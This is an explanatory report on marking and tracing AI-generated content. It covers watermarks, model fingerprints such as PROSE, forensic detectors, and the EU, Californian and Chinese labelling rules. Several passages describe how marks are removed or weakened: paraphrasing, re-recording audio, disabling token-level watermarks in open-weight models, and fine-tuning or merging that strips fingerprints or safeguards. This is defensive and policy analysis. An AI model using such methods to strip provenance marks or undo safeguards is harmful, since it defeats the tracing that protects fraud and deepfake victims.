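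If the suspect model runs on somebody else's computers, the examiner usually sees only its answers. Developers have devised planted fingerprints for this situation. With most of them, the developer trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret question and later asks the suspect model the same question.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, propose a less conspicuous method called PROSE. They train a model to arrange the meaning of its conclusions in certain private patterns whenever it answers questions on one subject, such as mathematics. The wording can vary as long as the underlying structure stays the same. To test a suspect model, the owner asks M ordinary questions on the subject and counts the answers that fit a pattern. The owner claims a match only if the count exceeds

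M × p + √((M/2) × ln(1/α)),

where p is a cautious estimate of how often an unmarked model fits a pattern by chance, and α is the false positive rate the owner will accept. With 100 questions, p at 2.95 percent and α at one in a thousand, this comes to 21.5, which the researchers round up to 22. The three models they had marked for mathematics scored between 96 and 100.

They compared PROSE with five earlier methods on two Qwen models and one Llama model. All six methods recognised the unaltered marked models, and none mistook an unmarked model for a marked one. The table shows how many tests each fingerprint survived when someone changed the model or used its answers to train a new one.

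| Method | What the developer plants | Half the parameters removed | Further training | New model trained on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | Secret questions and replies | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Secret questions and replies | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Over 1,000 secret questions and replies | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
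| CTCC | A reaction to links between turns of a conversation | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | A green-list watermark in one subject | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| PROSE | Patterns of meaning in one subject | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

PROSE did best by a wide margin, but Sun and colleagues designed it and chose the tests. The models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The promised false positive rate depends on p, which the researchers estimated from a few unmarked models. An unrelated model might happen to phrase its conclusions in one of the private patterns much more often than those models did.

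The last column bears on what a match proves. A new model inherited the PROSE fingerprint when only 5 percent of its 1,000 training examples were the marked model's answers to mathematics questions. This helps an owner detect that a competitor has secretly trained a model on the owner's outputs. But a developer who unknowingly collected such answers from the internet might also produce a model that tests positive. The test would not show whether someone had copied the parameters, trained on the answers deliberately or picked them up by accident.

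There is less evidence about merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists it among the changes that can weaken many planted fingerprints, along with further training, compression and different instructions to the model. The table shows that results for one of these changes don't necessarily hold for another. Chain & Hash survived the loss of half the parameters every time but failed half of the tests after further training.

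Protecting fingerprints from someone determined to remove them is also an open problem. Sun and colleagues assumed that an opponent might know how PROSE works in general but not its private patterns. They say that someone who observed many ownership tests might infer some of the patterns and try to remove them, and they leave defences against this to future research. A court case could also expose a fingerprint, because the owner would have to explain the evidence.

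### Judging content that has no mark or record

Forensic detection doesn't require the provider's cooperation, so people can try it on the output of any model, including open-weight ones. Fritz compares this kind of detection to antivirus software, which people still need because not every program carries a trusted signature.

In controlled tests, detectors tell AI-generated pictures and videos from real ones with 80 to 99 percent accuracy, according to Fritz. Accuracy drops when the content comes from a model the detector was not trained on, or when the picture is small or blurry. Young and colleagues roughly estimate 95 percent accuracy for Microsoft's own image and video detectors when the generator is known and nobody has tried to evade detection. They cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70 percent on difficult test sets.

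Even a detector that is right about 95 percent of both real and AI-generated pictures can be wrong about many of the pictures it flags. If one picture in ten is AI-generated, then out of 1,000 pictures it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 45, so about a third of the flagged pictures would be real.

Detectors do worse against people who try to evade them. Research cited by Young and colleagues found that some detectors often caught less than 70 percent of deepfakes that had been deliberately altered, and in some cases less than 30 percent. Training detectors on such examples can restore some of the lost performance. In Microsoft's experiments, it reduced the success rate of one group of attacks from 41 to 2 percent, though new kinds of attack may still work.

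AI-generated text is even harder to detect. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, the detector DetectGPT caught 70 percent of passages from a small model, GPT-2, but only 14 percent from a larger one. After the GPT-2 passages were reworded, it caught fewer than 5 percent of them. OpenAI's detector caught 30 percent of passages from GPT-3.5, and the company withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. These detectors are old, but rewording is still a problem for newer ones. *DetectRL-X* (2026), which tested them in several languages, found that the same detector could do well after one kind of rewording and badly after another.

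The experts who drafted the EU's code concluded in 2026 that forensic detection could not yet meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Providers may offer it alongside marks, and may restrict the results to verified experts. This seems right given the error rates. Better detectors will not entirely solve the problem, because people will trust them more. Young and colleagues warn that the most reliable detectors' mistakes could do the most damage, especially when a detector labels a fake as real.

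### Which technique could support a duty to trace

Forensic detection is the weakest candidate. It estimates how likely it is that AI made something, and Zhao and colleagues note that most detectors do not even indicate the model version, let alone the user.

A model fingerprint can support a narrower duty. A regulator could require developers to plant fingerprints in their models, then use them to identify the model behind an unmarked service and take the matter up with the service's operator. The evidence for this is promising but comes from small models tested under favorable conditions. Even a correct match traces the model only to its developer.

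Only stored records can lead to a user, and only if the provider stores the account name with each output or fingerprint. A log of outputs alone, which is what the EU's code seems to require, would confirm that a text came from the provider's system but not show who requested it. Even the account holder may not be the culprit, because accounts can be shared or stolen, just as the first buyer of a gun may not be the person who used it in a crime.

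Investigators also need to know which provider to ask for logs. The markings on a gun identify its manufacturer, but a paragraph without a watermark could have come from any chatbot. Zhao and colleagues count the resulting need for coordination among the main drawbacks of keeping records. A watermark that identified the provider would largely remove that need, even if it carried no information about the user, because the provider could then use its logs to find the account.

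A tracing duty built this way would need a fixed period for keeping logs that users could not shorten. It would miss open-weight models that people run themselves. A fingerprint in the output of such a model would identify only the model, which anyone could have downloaded.

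## What current laws require of AI providers

The EU, California and China all require AI providers to mark what their systems produce, but none requires the mark to name the user. China's rules have applied since September 2025. The European and Californian rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in the state | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public |
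| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Mark | Machine-readable; for most media, the code of practice calls for signed metadata and a watermark | Hidden; gives the provider, system, time and a unique identifier | Visible label, plus metadata with the provider's name or code |
| Public detector | Required | Required | Not required |
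| Tampering | Under the code, providers' terms must forbid it | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | Left to other laws |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

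### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

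The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, even if another company developed the model inside it. A start-up that builds a picture app on someone else's model can rely on that model's watermark, but remains responsible if the watermark is inadequate. The duty also covers foreign companies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that it applies to American businesses whose AI outputs reach users in the EU.

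The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain how to apply the duty. Their exceptions include standard editing. According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines also exclude source code, because they treat it as a technical output unlikely to mislead anyone. The firm thinks this probably covers comments within the code, but not separate documentation or explanations that the same system writes.

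A late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Lawmakers wanted to give them time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply immediately.

The same amendment divides enforcement of the duty between the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities generally handle the rest, such as the start-up's picture app. The AI Office can impose further payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company delays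 obeying its decisions. It must publish those decisions, including any penalties.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 50(2) does not specify which kind of mark to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, is more specific. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

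Signatories must add both digitally signed metadata and a watermark to pictures, sound, video, and text in files such as PDFs. The drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the act's requirements. The two techniques fail in different circumstances; for example, a screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. A signatory may use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well as the two together.

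Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. It calls for one in texts longer than 200 tokens and exempts very short texts. A chatbot could therefore write thousands of short product reviews without marking any of them. The exemption is still sensible, because watermarks are unreliable in short texts.

The required metadata need only record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code encourages signatories to add the names of the system and the company but does not require it. The digital signature will often identify the company anyway, until someone removes the metadata. Logging outputs is also optional.

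Signatories must also provide a free detector. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, police, journalists or researchers. Signatories must give the general public access to the detector if the public may see the content, though they may limit access to detectors of text watermarks. The detector may not keep what people submit to it. On request, it must give the user a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the content, so that the user can later show what the detector reported.

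Under the code, if a signatory goes out of business and nobody replaces its detector, it must hand the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content. Similarly, American gun dealers who close must send their records to ATF.

The code's rules on tampering are weaker than the American ban on removing a gun's serial number. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must forbid people to remove or tamper with metadata marks, but the code itself does not bind users. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools meant to get around the marks. The code only encourages signatories that run social networks or search engines to preserve metadata.

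### Tests without a pass mark

The code supplies part of the reference test that a performance standard for AI marks would need. It lists ordinary handling that marks should survive, including compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and re-recording sound from a loudspeaker. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal, copying and alteration, choosing the attacks that seem plausible for their product.

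Providers must run these tests before launch and regularly afterwards, on content of varying length, size and subject. They must measure errors on their own marked outputs and also on other content, which should reveal false positives. As far as possible, they must test on data they did not use to develop the system.

But the code does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use their own and follow the industry's best practices. They may bring in independent experts but do not have to. This is a little like letting each gunmaker choose the piece of steel used to calibrate metal detectors. The choice of benchmark matters, as OpenAI and Meta got different results for the same text watermark.

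The drafters had a reason to leave out numerical thresholds: one that suits photographs would be far too strict for 200-token texts, and one set in June 2026 might soon be out of date. Regulators can still request a signatory's compliance documents and access to its marks and detectors. A regulator that used this access to run the same test on every provider could compare them even without an official threshold.

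### One detector or a hundred

A person who finds a suspicious picture usually does not know which company's system might have made it. This causes little trouble for signed metadata, because the code requires signatories to use an established standard that anyone can read. Watermarks are harder to check, because the person could in theory have to consult a separate detector for each of the 103 organisations that had signed the part of the code for providers by 18 November 2026.

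Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries, so that a shared tool can send a picture to many detectors and collect the results. They can also use a public signpost, a simple mark in the content that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. Other options are to build a joint detector that others may join, or to find another solution that works comparably well.

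A signpost would require much less computing than sending each picture to every detector. But everyone has to be able to read the signpost, so an attacker could study it more easily than a secret watermark. If a picture loses its signpost, a checker could still send it to every detector. The code forbids signatories from choosing a solution that weakens their other watermarks or creates new opportunities for misuse.

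### California's identifiers

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires more information than the European law does. The hidden mark, which the act calls a latent disclosure, must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The act applies to pictures, video and sound but not to text.

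A second law, AB 853, postponed the start of California's SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began. The chairs of the group that drafted the European code's marking rules said that California's law had "played an instrumental role" in their work, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942. A company that sells in both places can probably design one marking system for pictures if the system includes California's identifiers.

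California amended the act again less than two months after it took effect. SB 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) became law on 30 September and applied immediately. It removed the original threshold of more than a million monthly visitors or users, so the duty now also applies to small developers whose systems the public can use in California. It also excludes minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and adjusting brightness, and requires the mark to show whether AI created or only altered the content.

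SB 1000 also dropped a requirement that providers offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author, again Becker, who worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. People learn of a hidden mark only if they or a platform check for it, so dropping the requirement makes the act depend more on detectors and platforms.

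Each provider must offer a free public tool that checks whether the provider's system created or altered an item. The tool must accept an uploaded file or a link, and must let other software send it queries. A provider can now direct users to somebody else's tool instead, if that tool meets the same requirements. Neither version of the act requires a minimum detection rate.

The identifiers resemble a gun's serial number, but the act does not require the records that would make them as useful for tracing. It does not say what the unique identifier must refer to or require the provider to log who requested each picture. The public tool may reveal personal information only with the express consent of the person concerned. A provider that keeps account records could match them to the identifier when investigators ask, but another could comply with the act without keeping such records.

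California's penalties are also much lighter than Europe's. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million if courts count only the number of days. In Europe, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's penalty could ruin a small developer but would have little effect on one of the largest.

Providers that license their systems have some responsibility for what licensees do. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a warning. A licensee that gets a warning must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If it doesn't, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. But providers do not have to monitor their licensees, so the rule applies only when they learn of a violation.

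### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

AB 853 extends California's rules beyond AI providers. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users must check the content they distribute for provenance data. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI made or substantially altered something, or that a camera captured it, and must let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip standard provenance data or digital signatures, as far as technically feasible.

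The new rules for large platforms come close to creating the checkpoints that AI marks have mostly lacked. Indicator's audits found that platforms often failed to label AI content as they had promised. From January, large platforms that break the rules risk penalties of $5,000 a day.

The duty covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications. A platform would have to read a Content Credential but could probably ignore a company's private watermark. Becker warned that platforms would not read new kinds of mark that don't work with current standards, and so would never tell users about them. SB 1000 tries to close this gap by requiring AI providers' marks to follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards.

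From January 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download will also be prohibited from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. This rule matters mainly for open-weight models.

For devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must put a hidden mark in recordings by default, again as far as is technically feasible. The mark gives the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date. The Assembly committee describes the whole plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying both labels online. If it works, a missing mark will slowly become more informative. But people keep phones and cameras for years, so many genuine photographs will lack a mark long after 2028, just as older pistols would have remained in use under California's microstamping law.

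### China's visible and hidden labels

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, require two kinds of label. Services whose output might confuse or mislead the public must add a visible or audible label, such as a notice at the start of a text, a caption on a picture or a spoken announcement in a recording. The second label, in the file's metadata, records that the content is synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number.

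The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a screenshot can remove the hidden label. The visible label is more likely to survive, but anyone can see where it is and crop or delete it.

China requires more of platforms than the EU does. A platform must check the metadata of uploads and add a notice if it finds an AI label. If it finds no label but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform must add a notice that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no label or statement from the uploader, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output. The platform then adds its own name or code to the metadata.

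These three grades handle uncertain evidence well because viewers can see whether a notice is based on a label, a user's statement or a guess. But the last grade depends on forensic detection, so some genuine pictures will be marked as suspected fakes.

The measures also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools or services to help others do so. This prohibition is closer to the American law on serial numbers than anything in the European or Californian rules, because it applies to individuals as well as companies. Neither of those forbids everyone to forge a label. The prohibition will be difficult to enforce, because removing a label usually leaves no trace.

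A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs, including a record of who received the copy, for at least six months. This is the three regimes' clearest requirement to keep records that can be traced to a user. The logs resemble a gun dealer's sales records, but they cover only copies without the visible label and must be kept for a much shorter time.

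The United States has no federal equivalent of these regimes. Senators reintroduced the COPIED Act in April 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would have a federal agency develop standards for watermarks and provenance information and would restrict removing that information. Becker said in August 2026 that California was acting "in the absence of federal leadership".

### Laws against deception

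The three regimes aim to stop people from being deceived about where content came from. The European code lists misinformation, large-scale manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks. In California, Becker's office emphasises faked election material and scams that use cloned voices, but acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud.

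The European guidelines exempt source code because it is unlikely to mislead a reader, and that reason applies to harmful programs as well as harmless ones. California's law does not cover text. Neither law makes the duty to mark content depend on how much damage the content could do.

The EU amendment that postponed the marking duty also bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day as the marking deadline for older systems. Watermarking this material would not make it lawful, and the suggested safeguards, such as training the system to refuse, act before the harm occurs.

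The regimes differ more over tracing. Article 50(2) requires only that outputs be detectable as artificial. California and China also call for marks that identify the provider and include a number identifying the item. Like Swiss explosives taggants, these marks lead only to the maker, so investigators would still need the provider's records to identify the user.

### Evidence of compliance

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU AI Act's marking rule applied and found that only 38 percent marked their pictures adequately in a machine-readable form. The other systems were not breaking the rule, so the 38 percent is best used as a baseline for later audits. The figure also counts each system equally. A few large companies produce many of the pictures people see, so the share of pictures with a mark may have been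 quite different.

According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, just before the duty began, and 266 had signed by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the part for providers. The image company Midjourney, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were not on the November list, but they may comply with the law by other means.

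These totals are a poor measure of how much AI content carries a mark. Most of the 266 signed only the part of the code about labelling deepfakes and published text, which is for organisations that use AI systems. They include the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. Even the 103 signatories to the part for providers include the airline Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, as well as firms that sell marking tools.

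The new text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence, though this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of what they switched on. Repeating an audit like *Missing the Mark* after 2 December would show how many of the smaller systems followed.

Signing the code may also protect companies less than they expect. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate and tells companies that it offers a "legally certain pathway". But the July amendment says such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the act. The code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory whose watermark works badly could therefore still be fined.

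### Where the wording outruns the technology

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) matches the AI Act's four requirements to measurements that researchers use for text watermarks, such as how often a detector finds the mark after editing. It then compares the main types of watermark on each requirement, and none met all four. Interoperability was the hardest to assess because researchers had hardly studied it, so the paper had to propose its own criteria.

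The European Commission's technical studies, published in 2026, reviewed the literature and reached similar conclusions. To address this, the code calls for combining techniques and judging them together. That helps with pictures, but free-form text gets only one of them, and text is where watermarks are weakest.

The code's list of ordinary handling also includes replacing words with synonyms and re-recording audio as it plays aloud. Current watermarks often do not survive these changes, and signed metadata does not help with either.

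California's wording is even more ambitious, requiring the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The technology news site TechInformed contrasted the original version of this phrase with the C2PA coalition's statement that people can remove provenance metadata. A Durable Content Credential would come closer to meeting the requirement, though people may be able to remove its watermark too. Becker conceded in 2026 that his first act did not accurately describe the leading technologies, and that some marks could not yet withstand file compression or deliberate attack.

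Both laws require marks only as far as they are technically feasible. A provider can therefore defend a weak watermark by showing that nobody else has a better one. But the duty can also become stricter without new legislation, unlike the one in the American law on undetectable guns. Once one company shows that a text watermark can survive heavy editing, its competitors will find it harder to argue that this isn't feasible.

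Under the European code, signatories use their own tests to judge what is feasible. The AI Office can endorse common benchmarks, which would replace those tests. The Commission can impose common rules only if it finds the code inadequate.

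## Dangerous outputs that a marking duty reaches or misses

An AI provider can refuse requests it recognises as dangerous, whereas an explosives manufacturer can't tell which stick of dynamite will end up in a bomb. Marks on AI outputs therefore matter mainly for outputs whose danger the provider did not recognise, and for harmless outputs that someone later misuses. For example, a recording of a woman saying she has lost her phone and needs money is harmless in a radio play, but a fraudster could use it to trick her father into sending money.

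A law that required marks only on dangerous outputs would achieve little, because a provider that could identify them would do better not to produce them. The duty has to cover harmless outputs too, so a mark does not indicate that an output is dangerous. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the provider refused nine out of ten of those, about one marked output in 100,000 would be harmful.

How much the mark helps with that one output varies with the type of harm.

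| Output | Can it carry a mark? | Who might check? | Other ways to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video or picture used for fraud | Yes | Social networks, banks, police | Forensic detection; contacting the person shown |
| Cloned voice on the phone | Yes, but re-recording can destroy it | Almost nobody during the call | Calling the person back |
| Sexual image made without consent | Yes | Platforms and police | Victims' reports; content fingerprints of reported images |
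| Child sexual abuse material | Yes, but offenders often use open-weight models | Platforms and police | Content fingerprints of known images |
| Harmful text | Only if it is fairly long | Platforms and researchers | Spam filters; links between accounts |
| Malicious code | Weakly | Almost nobody | Antivirus software |
| AI-designed biological sequence | Researchers have tested marks | DNA-synthesis companies | Screening of orders |

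### Deepfakes used for fraud

Marks are in principle well suited to preventing fraud, because victims would not pay if they knew the person on the screen or phone was fake. The EU's marking duty also covers single-purpose tools, such as voice cloners, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site that examined the draft guidelines.

Marks are hard to check in time to stop a fraudulent phone call. A social network can read the marks in a fake advertisement before showing it to anyone, and California will soon require large platforms to look for standard provenance data. A phone call has no such checkpoint. The victim has no file to upload to a detector, and the fraudster may be playing the voice through a loudspeaker, which current audio watermarks often do not survive. Hanging up and calling the relative on a known number works whether or not the voice carries a mark.

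A mark can still help afterwards if someone recorded the call. If the watermark identified the provider, police would know whose account records to request. If the fraudster had stripped the mark, it might be hard to hold anyone else responsible. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) considers a deepfake that spreads widely after someone removes a robust mark, and finds it unclear which companies would be liable under the AI Act and for how much.

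When an output has no mark, platforms and banks have to rely on forensic detection. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helped draft the EU's code of practice, warns that such detection works better for some faces, languages and contexts than for others. Some victims would therefore get less protection.

### Sexual images of adults and children

A fake sexual picture of a real person harms that person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. WITNESS notes that people often make and share these pictures privately, where the code's labelling duties do not apply, and that a label does little to protect the victim. It points instead to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and to a directive on violence against women. These laws give victims ways to have pictures removed and to seek redress.

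A mark could still help police identify the app that made a picture. Content fingerprints are more useful for stopping the picture's spread, because a platform can compute one from a reported picture and block further copies, whatever system made the original.

Platforms already use fingerprint matching to find known child sexual abuse material, but an offender with an image generator can keep making new pictures. Fernandez suggests that platforms could also watermark every item on upload, which might let them catch copies that fingerprint matching misses. A platform could do this even for pictures from systems that add no mark, but the watermark would lead back only to the first upload.

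Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries whether or not AI made it, so a mark has little bearing on whether police should act. It could help them decide which cases are most urgent, since a photograph, unlike a wholly synthetic picture, may show a real child who needs rescuing. But investigators could not safely assume that a marked picture shows no real child, because offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real children, and a watermark such as Google's cannot show whether AI made a whole picture or changed part of one.

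### Harmful text and malicious code

The EU's code calls for a watermark only once a text reaches 200 tokens, and many scam messages and abusive posts are shorter than that. In longer texts, knowing that AI was involved often makes no difference to the harm. Instructions for a crime work equally well with a watermark, and threats are just as frightening.

Text marks are more promising for finding organised campaigns. An investigator who suspects that 20 accounts belong to the same operation can test their posts together. In the earlier green-list example, a marked post of 50 tokens has an average z of about 2.1, which is too weak to act on. Twenty such posts contain 1,000 tokens and together score about 9.5, which chance would almost never produce. This works only if the same marked system wrote most of the posts and nobody edited them much. The investigator also needs a reason other than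 the scores to group the accounts, because the highest-scoring posts in a large collection would look marked together even if none were.

EU law is looser on marking malicious code than malicious prose. The EU's experts were still asking for advice on how to mark software code when they published their first draft in December 2025, and the final guidelines exempted it. Marks in code are often weak anyway, and many programs reach their victims in compiled form. Compiling removes the comments and usually the variable names, where much of a watermark would be.

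The exemption probably makes little difference to defenders. Antivirus software looks for known malicious programs and suspicious behaviour, and both methods work on code from any author. Programmers use the same AI systems for ordinary work, so a security team that treated every AI mark as a warning would mostly investigate harmless software. A mark would be more useful after an attack, when it could direct investigators to a provider that keeps logs.

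### AI-designed biological sequences

Researchers watermarked DNA sequences well before generative AI. Fernandez cites work from 2002 and 2007 on uses such as protecting intellectual property in genetically modified organisms and tracing infectious agents. Researchers have since proposed and tested marks for AI-designed proteins.

The EU's marking duty probably does not cover biological sequences designed by AI. A sequence can be written as text, but the Commission exempts source code because it is unlikely to mislead a reader, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to sequences.

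Biology has a natural checkpoint that most AI content lacks. Turning a design into physical DNA usually involves a company that makes DNA to order, and many of these companies compare orders with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

Screening is meant to show whether a sequence might be dangerous, while a mark would show that an AI system designed it. Most AI-designed sequences have legitimate uses, such as medicines, so a mark alone would be a poor reason to refuse an order. An unmarked sequence could still be dangerous, since dangerous sequences also exist in nature. A mark could complement screening by prompting a closer look at an unfamiliar design or leading investigators to the provider after an incident. It could not replace screening, which also covers designs from people who used no AI or a model that doesn't mark its outputs.

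### Who controls the mark in an open-weight model

All of this depends on the system adding a mark, and the person who runs an open-weight model decides whether it does.

The software that picks each token adds a text watermark, and that software is separate from the model's parameters. Someone who downloads the parameters can pick tokens with ordinary random numbers instead, which leaves no watermark. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users can disable this kind of mark, as well as filters and other safeguards outside the model.

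The EU's marking duty still applies to a company that builds a public service on an open-weight model. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that the European Commission's final guidelines keep open-source AI systems within Article 50 but distinguish them from open-source components, such as a model that is not a complete system. An app that generates pictures therefore has to mark its output even if its model is free to download, but a developer that publishes only the model's parameters may not have to mark anything.

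The rules also mostly don't cover individuals who run the model at home. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes a partial exception in the draft guidelines, under which a private individual who publishes a deepfake about a matter of public interest may have to disclose it. That duty relies on the honesty of the person who made the deepfake, so it will not deter someone who intends to deceive.

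### Marks trained into the parameters

A developer can instead build the mark into the model's parameters, as Stable Signature and P2Mark do, so that users have to alter the model to remove it.

People often alter open-weight models for ordinary reasons. They train them further on their own data, store the parameters less precisely so the model fits on a smaller computer, cut out parts that contribute little, or merge several models into one. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that current marks for attributing content can become undetectable after common changes like these. A mark could therefore disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

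There is also no standard test of how long marks last when people make several changes in a row, such as merging models and then training a new one on the merged model's answers. Casper and colleagues say that such changes are standard practice with open-weight models, but that nobody has yet produced a content watermark designed to withstand them.

Some model fingerprints, such as PROSE, have lasted better. But an examiner can query a suspect model many times to check for a fingerprint, while a content watermark has to be readable in a single picture or paragraph.

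Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that marks in downloadable models have "inherently limited" security, because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. A provider that runs its own model can keep the key secret on its own computers.

Few developers of open-weight models report using such techniques. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of 16 widely used or frequently misused models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Stable Diffusion. They found no mention of methods for tracing a model or its output for safety purposes. Some developers may have used them without saying so, but the public can do little with a mark it hasn't been told about.

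For the most serious harms, developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model by filtering its training data. For an open-weight model, this is the closest thing to a refusal that users cannot easily switch off. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological risk, but also one in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also warn that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

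### The dispute over the EU code

The EU's experts first proposed, in their draft of 17 December 2025, that signatories releasing open-weight models would build marks into the parameters during training. Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) notes that the draft covered these models even though the AI Act exempts them from some of its other rules. Under a separate measure, all signatories that develop generative models would add marking techniques before putting the models on the market. This was meant to help smaller companies, which could then build on a model that already marked its output.

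The second draft, in March 2026, dropped the measure on open-weight models. WITNESS asked the drafters to restore it. It argued that without it, commercial services would mark their output but individuals using open-weight models informally would have no obligation at any stage, and that people who spread disinformation on purpose operate in that gap.

WITNESS proposed that the original developer add the mark, that people who train the model further preserve it where they can, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute keep their mark or are given one. It accepted that current marks do not fully withstand heavy retraining or merging, but thought this was a reason to improve them, and that even imperfect marks create some friction.

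The final code, published in June, only encourages model developers to add marks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the requirements for models as "softened". In July, WITNESS called the lack of a duty for open-weight models a major gap.

The open-source side raised several good objections, which WITNESS called legitimate and described as mainly about technical feasibility and the limits of marks in the parameters. A developer could spend money on a mark that disappeared the first time somebody adapted the model. The developer would also be promising something about copies it could no longer control.

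The open-source side also has support in the law. Slaughter and May note that Article 50 imposes duties on AI systems only, so the first draft required more of model developers than the act does. According to the Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations beyond the act. A mandatory measure for models would have been hard to reconcile with that, although WITNESS considers such a measure within the law's scope.

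Another argument is that a burdensome duty could reduce the benefits of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, count innovation, wider access to AI and independent safety research among these benefits. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let outside researchers study a model close to the leading ones of its time.

WITNESS is right that the final code leaves a gap, but restoring the measure would have closed only part of it. The code is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the measure could decline to sign. Casual users who download the popular version of a model and run it unchanged are the most likely to keep its mark. Someone planning a disinformation campaign has more reason to look for a version without the mark.

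WITNESS's idea of involving hosting sites is more promising, since a few large sites distribute many of these models. California's rule for such sites, which takes effect in January 2027, will be an early test. The EU could also revisit the issue when its AI Office reviews the code, which it must do at least every two years.

### How much harm comes from unmarked systems

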